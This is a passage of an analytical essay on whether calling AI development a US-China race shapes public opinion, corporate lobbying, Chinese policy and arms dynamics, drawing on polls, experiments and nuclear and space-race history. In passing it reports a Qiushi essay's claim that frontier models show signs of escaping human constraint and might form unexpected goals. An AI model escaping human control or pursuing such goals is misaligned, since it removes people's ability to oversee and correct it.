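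Calling this change a 27% fall is misleading because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to 2, the same change would be a fall of about 5%. The change was roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18%, and disagreement, strong or otherwise, rose from 14% to 20%. Zhang and Dafoe's summary, that the message "slightly decreases" support, is fairer.

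There is also some reason to doubt that the effect is real. The war-risk and common-humanity messages began with the same paragraph and differed only in the quotation that followed. If that paragraph's warning about uncontrollable weapons had changed people's minds, both messages should have worked. Musk's line about a third world war may have made the difference. But with six comparisons, the chance that at least one would look significant even if none of the messages had any effect could be as high as about one in four.

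The nationalist message didn't increase support for military AI. If anything, support was slightly lower than among people who read no message. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that a single speech about beating China could rally the public behind military AI.

But everyone in the experiment had already read about an arms race, including the people who received no further message. Both statements also mentioned the arms race, and one warned about falling behind China. So the experiment shows only how people who have read about a race respond to reading more about it. To test the race frame itself, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a group that read about American and Chinese AI research without any mention of a race.

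In the experiment, people who wanted more investment in military AI were about as likely as others to want cooperation with China. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, although politicians often present the two policies as alternatives.

### Newer experiments

Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist message didn't move opinion, but other messages about China have. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* reports an experiment in which messages about the threat from China shifted the foreign policy preferences of Democrats and Republicans in parallel, whoever delivered them. The messages didn't reduce the two parties' dislike of each other.

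Information about risk seems to affect public support for autonomous weapons more than the identity of the enemy does. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the US, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

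Race talk can also affect the Chinese public. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the US, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with degrees. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. This is a modest version of what critics of the race frame predict, since people became more willing to give up some privacy to help their side compete, although sharing data is very different from skipping safety tests.

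Warnings about extinction may not mobilise the public much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If talk of survival motivates people only weakly, the total war frame may mobilise the public less than its defenders hope, although the fear of losing to a rival is different from the fear of losing to a machine.

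Three small pilot studies tested more dramatic messages. In one, about half of 42 members of an online chat group imagined being the American president and learning that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. They then rated four kinds of cooperation between the US and China over the next century as five to nine percentage points more likely than the others did (p = 0.040). These ratings measured what participants expected, not what they wanted.

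A similar scenario had no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation among 40 Americans. In that scenario, 90% of the conservatives and 20% of the liberals authorised a strike on China. An exercise in which 39 Americans considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence also had no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. Most participants already favoured cooperation. The pilots are too small to support a conclusion in either direction, because with about 20 people in a group, only a very large effect would show up reliably.

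### Why polls seem to contradict each other

Polls can make Americans look eager to win an AI race or eager to slow down. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important. Most of this gap comes from which answers are counted as "important", since another 34% told Pew that American leadership was somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%.

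Neither question asked what people would give up to stay ahead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of the 2,702 voters Change Research surveyed in April preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, most voters it surveyed wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. People can want both stricter rules and an American lead, so only a question that makes them choose can show which they care about more.

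Poll results also depend on how the question describes the sacrifice. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll from September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. People probably think of "stricter rules" as a burden on companies and "slow down" as a sacrifice by the country.

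Answers also depend on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules. TIME reported that in a 2024 poll by the institute, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the careful option also promised to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who worried about China had a reason to choose it.

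Some poll questions lead people towards an answer. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) told voters that China had made rapid advances and caught up with the US, then offered three responses. Of those polled, 47% chose a threat to national security, 30% chose a threat to the economy and 23% weren't concerned. Two of the three answers described a threat, so it isn't surprising that most people chose one of them.

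Answers also shift when pollsters ask people to think about a rival. America's New Majority Project asked the same question before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while support for limits fell from 66% to 50% but remained more common. The poll had no control group, and people who are asked the same question again after hearing an argument can guess which answer the pollster has in mind.

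Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI, but 53% did if other countries developed them first. The added condition changes the situation as well as the wording, and it is reasonable to want a weapon more when an enemy has it. The increase also resembles the security dilemma, since each country's public may support building the weapon because the other country has built it.

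The sponsors also deserve some suspicion, since the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution and a coalition of artists' groups paid for the poll reported in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026). But the preference for safety rules also appears in polls by organisations with less at stake. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

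*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a better method for measuring trade-offs. People in seven countries judged policies whose features varied at random, so that the effect of each feature could be estimated. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation. So the wording of a question considerably changes the size of the majority for safety rules, but seldom turns it into a minority.

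Pew's survey also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the US was, although the best American models were some months ahead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%), but much less likely to consider American leadership extremely or very important (34% to 54%). How much people care about winning therefore seems to depend on more than which country they think is ahead.

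### The public and the people who decide

The public doesn't decide how fast AI develops. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% of Americans held that view in an autumn poll. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought it highly important to compete with China. President Trump has nevertheless resisted slowing down because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. Public demand for speed probably didn't lead him to that position.

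If race language affects policy, it may therefore work by persuading officials directly, or by giving them a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. A national survey can't detect either effect, because it includes almost nobody who makes these decisions. Officials also know more than most respondents, which should make any one message less persuasive to them, but they may hear the same message from colleagues and lobbyists for years. In some games, a competitive name changed people's choices only after several rounds, which suggests that repetition could matter.

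Public opinion can still limit what officials do. Other experiments have found that seeing poll results changes politicians' views on international issues, and that public resistance makes military officers more wary of recommending force. A message that changed public opinion could therefore change policy later. But opinion depends so much on the question that politicians have a lot of freedom. A senator who wants to race can accurately quote RAND's figures, and one who wants stricter rules can accurately quote Change Research's.

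Company executives have less reason to follow polls, since they answer mainly to investors and customers and watch their competitors closely. Voters can influence them by electing people who will regulate them, but that takes years, and a company can release several new models in that time.

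## What American and Chinese texts show about race language

Officials and chief executives seldom take part in message tests, but their speeches, testimony, plans and advertisements can be studied. Researchers usually choose a collection of these texts, decide what counts as race language, and record who used it, when and for what purpose. Others read a few influential texts closely. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, written by an institute that thinks AI could wipe out humanity, an investor who wants to build it faster, and a group concerned with the harm it does now. They asked who wins and who loses in each imagined future, and whether people can still change course. They think such stories can narrow the range of policies governments consider. That is plausible, but a manifesto isn't evidence of what any government considered.

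Texts seldom show what their words caused. If a company warns Congress about China in March and Congress raises spending on military AI in October, both may have been reacting to something China did in February. Texts are more useful for ruling causes out, since words that first appeared after a decision can't have caused it.

### Competition in the news, 2012 to 2019

For *Mainframes*, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from the news agency Reuters and two American publications, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for any description of AI development as a contest between two or more actors. This category was much broader than the race frame, because it included a "battle for talent" or a rivalry between two companies as well as arms races and "Sputnik moments".

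The number of articles that used competition language grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. As a made-up example, if the number rose from 30 of 100 articles to 200 of 1,000, readers would see far more talk of competition, but its share would have fallen from 30% to 20%. CSET attributes the decline to reporting on AI becoming more sophisticated and varied. There were also fewer articles about AI in the early years, so a handful of them could have changed the share considerably.

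CSET then sorted the articles by purpose. Most used competition to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the idea. In the US, these calls for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments. China's government isn't among them, but a search of English-language publications would have missed most of what it said in Chinese.

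### What companies have used China to argue for

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, examines how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws on the paper, begins in 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the American government, telling intelligence officials that OpenAI had to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying in the Senate about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.

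Companies and campaigners have since cited China in support of quite different requests:

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on exports of chips to China |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on exports of chips |
| A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have required safety tests |
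| The American Edge Project, which Meta funds | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |
| OpenAI | More data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data |

Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win, but they disagree about what winning means. If it means reaching AGI first, it makes sense to keep chips away from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and on that view America should sell as many chips as it can. So an official who accepts that the US is in a race could support either policy, depending on what they think winning means.

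Nobody in the table used China to argue for more caution at home. This may be partly because the paper set out to trace how companies used the argument, and a company that cited China in favour of safety rules would be a less obvious example. But race language and safety rules can go together. According to *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025), the Biden administration saw a race that America could lead but not necessarily win, so it tried to slow China down while promoting safe AI at home.

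Military contracts show how hard it is to establish what race language causes. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But AI also improved enormously in those years, which would have interested the Pentagon even without talk of China.

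When Wang bought the "AI War" advertisement in January 2025, his company already sold AI to the military. The ad's five-point plan for winning was therefore advice to the president from a supplier, though it could still be good advice.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it in support of every proposal. It isn't clear whether OpenAI was spreading the race frame or repeating it to an administration that already used it. One way to find out would be to compare these proposals with what OpenAI asks of governments that don't see China as their main rival. If it asks them for the same data centres and copyright rules but gives other reasons, it is probably using China to sell its proposals rather than making them because of China.

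### A convenient claim can still be true

Defenders of the race frame can reply that the companies' self-interest doesn't make them wrong. An oil company may have selfish reasons for predicting that a country will need more oil, and the prediction may still be right. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chip and data-centre companies. Those investments give him a reason to encourage the spending he called for, but they also suggest that he believes his own forecast.

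An official should still give less weight to a warning that a company would have issued anyway. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that China is racing to AGI. If companies would warn of a race 90% of the time whether or not there was one, the warning should leave the estimate at 40%. If they would warn 90% of the time when there was a race and 60% when there wasn't, the estimate should rise to 50%. The warning isn't evidence against a race in either case.

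The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, concentrates on catastrophic risks, and the magazine's editor, Shakeel Hashim, is one of the paper's four authors. The article discloses both facts and names the funder among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy towards China. Chinese officials who object to talk of a race also want the US to lift its chip controls. Everyone in this debate benefits if people believe them, so the claim that China is racing has to be checked against what China writes and does.

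### What China's plans contain

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he points out that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that China's leaders hadn't made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

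The plans mostly support them. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. Its goal is to spread AI to as many industries as possible, to help the economy and deal with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even that may sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

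These plans are fairly good evidence of what the government wants, because local officials and companies act on them. They are much weaker evidence that nothing else is happening, since a secret military programme wouldn't appear in them. But a state-led drive for AGI would probably require the government to centralise control of computing power, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

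Transformer also notes that Zhipu, a Chinese company that says it is pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up and a company such as Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. Lower investment could also reflect a lack of chips rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thinks that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, some of China's restraint could disappear once its companies have enough chips and money.

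### The case that China wants to lead

China is nevertheless competing, and its leaders say so openly. In its 2017 plan, the government said it wanted to combine AI with national defence and raise "comprehensive national power", in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He has also urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages", and the government calls AI "a new focus of international competition" in the AI+ framework, as Werbach notes.

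Investment backs China's language about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment (about $140 billion) and a Reuters report that the Chinese government had told the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US. That travel advice is a small step towards the secrecy of a real arms race.

Chinese companies may now be a better guide to China's AI aims than government plans. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that these companies take AGI seriously but don't yet expect superintelligence. That may not be very reassuring, because a company that automates AI research to save money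 could end up with much the same system as one that set out to build a superintelligence.

Whether China is racing therefore depends on what the race is for. If the aim is for the world to run on one country's technology, as Sacks thinks, China is a serious contestant, since Chinese companies already make many of the best models that anyone can download. If the aim is to build a superintelligence and dominate everyone else, the public evidence shows some Chinese companies moving in that direction but doesn't show a state project. American officials who say "race" without saying which one they mean can use evidence of the commercial race to justify the risks of the military one. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says some people in both countries think they are in a race. An American reader could easily mistake those people's views for national policy.

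Another difference, noted by the Lowy Institute, is that China's 2017 plan presents AI as part of "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", to be achieved in time for the centenaries of the Communist Party and the People's Republic. This is closer to a race against a deadline than a race against an opponent. It gives some reason to doubt that only fear of a rival can mobilise a country, though the plan also mentions national competitiveness.

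Bareis and Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the US, France and Germany. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary of the study, all four governments treated AI as inevitable and disruptive, and called for national leadership in response. A government that thinks this way may hurry to develop AI even if it never calls AI a race.

### Chinese objections to the race story

At the Shanghai Forum in May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gave a talk published as *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao's main practical point was that no country can control AI's development alone, because it depends on supply chains, researchers and skilled workers in many countries.

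Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, objects that the race story also makes speed the priority and makes information about risks harder to share. Each side sees the other's precautions as hostile moves, and politicians can't propose cooperation without seeming to make a concession. Xiao is particularly worried about accidents, such as an AI system malfunctioning and damaging a power grid. The other country may seem responsible, and the systems act so fast that there is little time to check. RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise centered on the same confusion between an enemy attack and a runaway AI.

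These are arguments rather than evidence that the race story has had such effects. Xiao doesn't expect competition to end, and Xiao's remedies include exchanges on how to test AI for safety, exercises about accidents, and a way for the two governments to talk when it is unclear who caused an AI incident. These are modest enough to be useful even if Xiao exaggerates the harm.

In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning in an essay on the problems of governing AI globally. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk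 to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

This is hard to reconcile with a China that cares only about winning, or with the claim that American race talk has silenced Chinese concern about safety. Nobody knows how much more openly that concern would be expressed without such talk. The essay also doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) did recommend slowing down "a bit" to lay a foundation for safety. But *China Daily* is a state newspaper that publishes in English largely for foreigners, so the article is weaker evidence of what officials tell each other. The article also gave the countries with the most advanced AI the greater responsibility for preventing reckless development, which suits China because it puts much of the burden on the US.

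青原 blames unnamed countries for the lack of trust between great powers, saying they treat AI too broadly as a security matter, have repeatedly imposed export controls, and have set up exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. The essay also mentions geopolitical narratives, but most of its specific complaints are about what those countries have done.

### How Chinese media retell hostile essays

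Critics of race language often fear that China will read American essays about defeating it and respond in kind. A researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI examined what Chinese readers had been told about four such works: *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* (by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues), and Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. All four predict superintelligence within a few years and discuss the US-China contest at length.

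*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) found that 85% of 61 Chinese sources took no position on the essay they described. Only 43% mentioned competition between the US and China, usually in passing. Competition came up in 60% of articles about *AI 2027* but in 18% of those about Amodei's essay, in which he calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat and describes an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence between the two countries, attracted just six articles.

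Chinese writers and editors often cut the hostile passages about China from American texts. A financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A recruitment firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities" in its translation. AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, published a timeline of *AI 2027* that left out everything about China. AI Frontiers argues that these were mostly decisions by individual writers and editors, who were avoiding a sensitive subject or thought their readers cared more about technology. Its evidence is that the originals are freely accessible and that some sources did discuss the passages about China.

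Perhaps more than a million people read about each of the two most popular essays, but many of them never saw the most provocative parts. State-affiliated outlets gave the essays little attention. This coverage doesn't fit very well with the simplest account of how race language provokes China, in which the Chinese public reads that America wants to defeat China and demands a response.

The study can't rule out a reaction among officials and military analysts, who matter more. They can read the originals and are the readers most likely to look for the passages about China. Neutral coverage of an essay also doesn't mean that readers felt neutral. Self-censored articles are unlikely to show anger, because a writer who won't repeat an insult to the Party probably won't write about being offended by it.

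The material the editors kept could itself encourage a race. Chinese readers learned that well-informed Americans expect superintelligence within a few years and think it will be enormously powerful. In some of the formal models, such confidence makes states more inclined to race, even if nobody has insulted them. The readers also learned that the technology might escape human control, which is a reason for caution. AI Frontiers is optimistic about this, partly because Chinese researchers and journalists help carry foreign debates into the country's regulations. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Western warnings about loss of control were still attracting attention in China in September 2026, when policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks.

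An essay by a private citizen also differs from a government plan, which other governments can reasonably treat as a statement of intent. The Chinese participant whom Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai was objecting to the White House's Action Plan.

### Responses to words and responses to chip controls

Even if China does speed up, American language may not be the reason. Since October 2022 the US has also restricted China's access to advanced chips, and a government might react to that in complete silence. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

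| | If China is responding to words | If China is responding to chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| When it changes course | After major speeches and plans, including those before October 2022 | After each new round of controls |
| What it does | Sets a target for AGI, pools computing power and becomes more secretive | Makes its own chips, and models that need less computing |
| What its officials complain about | Talk of dominance and victory | Sanctions and exclusion |
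| What happens if controls loosen while the talk gets louder | It hurries more | It works less hard to replace American chips |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the United States introduced broad chip controls, so a change in Chinese policy soon afterwards could be a reaction to the controls, the product or the excitement about it. But China announced its aim of world leadership in AI in 2017, five years before those controls and when American fears of losing an AI race to China were only beginning. Neither the fears nor the controls can have created the ambition, although either could have strengthened it.

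China's actions since then look more like a response to the controls, because anger about a speech would by itself have given the country little reason to economise on chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and how Chinese developers turned to chips that complied with the rules, better software and models that needed less computing.

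The complaints are more mixed. The *Qiushi* essay criticises other countries mostly for export controls and exclusive clubs, while Xiao and the participant in Shanghai objected to the language. Experts who advocate cooperation may be especially sensitive to hostile language because it weakens their position at home. That would be a real harm, though it wouldn't appear in any plan.

The Trump administration has come close to providing the test in the last row. It spoke more loudly about winning than Biden's had, but it also loosened some controls, such as by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as Rendall and colleagues note. China released the AI+ framework, which doesn't mention AGI, shortly after the American Action Plan, and the cautious phrase in the Five-Year Plan followed about eight months later. This is only mild evidence against a strong effect of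 words, because governments draft such plans over many months and China had good reason to doubt that the looser controls would last.

Treating words and controls separately may also understate the effect of the words, because they can help bring about controls. In autumn 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech linking advanced computing to national security. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats the speech as groundwork for two years of measures against Chinese firms. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a possible "snowball effect", in which tougher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. In that case, an American president who stopped talking about a race but kept the controls would do little to reassure China.

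Officials can want chip controls without believing in an arms race. CSET warned that the arms race story "obscures more than it reveals", and several people who had worked there went on to help design the controls. They may have wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons whether or not anyone called the contest a race, so it would be wrong to blame race language for everything the controls have led China to do.

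## What earlier arms races show about believing in a race

Many secret files from earlier arms races are now open, so historians can compare what leaders believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. Nobody can do this yet for American and Chinese AI. The earlier cases are weak evidence about the effect of the word "race" itself, because leaders relied more on secret reports than on slogans. But they show what governments do when they think they are in a race, and how hard it is for them to stop when they learn they aren't.

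### The German bomb

The scientists who first pressed for an American atomic bomb, many of them Jewish refugees, feared that Hitler would get one first. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. The warning also served his aim of speeding up the American project.

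That same month, Germany decided against a serious attempt. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also held back partly because they underestimated the Americans, thinking it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The Americans sped up partly because they overestimated the German project. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on that project in any role.

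The Allies found this out gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't treat this as final while there was a real possibility it was wrong. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, American investigators who had followed the troops into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. Groves seems to have had doubts until the following spring, when the Allies captured the German scientists and their equipment.

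Wellerstein thinks a German bomb was so unacceptable to someone like Groves that the mere possibility of one could justify nearly anything. The total war frame works the same way. In one version of the worked example, a country that thought losing was as bad as extinction should race if it saw more than about a 23% chance that its rival was racing, while Groves seems to have set his threshold close to zero.

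When the German threat disappeared, the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, at the end of 1944, and Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, says he was the only scientist who did. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why colleagues with similar doubts stayed. Most often they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. Security officials forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example was unlikely to influence others. In March 1944, while he still considered Germany a rival, Groves had also remarked at a dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

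In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) suggests that fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because the US would have struggled to justify spending 0.4% of its GDP on them in peacetime. A few years seems more plausible than a decade, since Britain had also decided in 1941 to build a bomb, Soviet physicists understood the principle, and the Cold War would soon have provided another reason to pay for one.

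The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had passed on. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, spying saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months, while the Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported estimates of about two years. The American example may have mattered more than the secrets. In May 1945 the leaders of the Soviet project asked for only about 400 more people for their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. The US had been racing against Germany, which had dropped out, and in doing so it helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union.

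### Truman's announcement of the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a clearer case of one side's words speeding up the other's work. In 1949 Soviet physicists recommended developing one, but Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the programme, did nothing. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the US would build one. Beria asked for draft orders as soon as he heard, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Holloway explains that the Soviets reacted less to the US test of a ten-megaton device in 1952 than they had to the announcement, because they didn't know how powerful the device was.

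However, Truman was announcing a decision, not choosing a metaphor. Beria had also been preoccupied with the first Soviet atomic test, so he might have turned to the hydrogen bomb in 1950 anyway. The episode supports the view that rivals respond to official statements of intent more than it supports the idea that they respond to slogans.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many American officials came to believe that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy the US bomber force on the ground. The figures below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

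| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers (the Air Force dissented, estimating about 50) |

Even the last estimate was too high. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the number of first-generation Soviet launchers in the field at four. The US had about 40 missiles. Robert McNamara became defence secretary in January 1961 and worked out within a few weeks that the gap was in America's favour. He recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the US had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviets about 300.

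The analysts had very little evidence, because they couldn't see into most of the Soviet Union. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them. They reasoned that the Soviets could have missiles they hadn't detected, and assumed that the Soviets would build missiles quickly. The Soviets had actually decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. But their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The CIA lists his statements among the influences on its estimates, so words did change what officials believed, though in this case the words were a rival's and they backfired on him.

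American politicians had their own reasons to repeat the story. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* cites reviews that found he chose to believe the Air Force's numbers. But his opponents couldn't yet prove him wrong, because definitive satellite evidence arrived only in late 1961, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

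The build-up outlasted the belief. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. Kennedy's science adviser recommended roughly ten times as many, and the head of the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. McNamara settled on 1,000, although he already knew that the gap was a myth. By 1967 the US also had 656 launchers on submarines. In McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he said that planners had to assume a "worst plausible case", and that whether the Soviets were really seeking the ability to disarm the US was in a sense irrelevant. He also warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in a passage that Miller and Arbatov quote in *Mad Momentum Redux?*

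The false belief in a missile gap can't explain the whole American build-up. Belfield thinks it brought American ICBMs forward by about five years, but Eisenhower had given them the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The belief probably affected how many missiles the US built more than when it built them.

After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union set out to match the American arsenal, and by the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 warheads. Holloway thinks its leaders did this less to destroy particular targets than to make the US treat them as equals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, objects to such "action-reaction" accounts because they treat America's opponents as "benign cogs" in a machine that the US drives. The objection has some force, since Soviet forces kept growing in the 1970s while the number of American missile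 launchers stayed level. But a country that starts far behind and only wants to catch up will also keep building for years after the leader stops.

### The race to the Moon

The White House's AI plan compares AI to the space race, which had a much clearer finish than either nuclear contest. In April 1961, days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked for a space programme that the US could win. The next month he proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union was well ahead in human spaceflight, but its leaders didn't approve a Moon landing until August 1964, so for three years the US was racing towards a goal its rival hadn't adopted.

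The space race is the best historical case for the claim that a race mobilises effort. NASA's budget grew about fivefold between 1961 and 1965, and Belfield puts Apollo's peak cost at 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project's. In 1962 Kennedy told the head of NASA privately that he wasn't that interested in space and that the expense made sense only because of the contest with the Soviets. The enthusiasm faded after the US won. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and after 1972 nobody walked on the Moon for at least half a century. If talk of a race attracted money for AI safety research in the same way, the money might disappear once someone had won, which could be when the world needed the research most.

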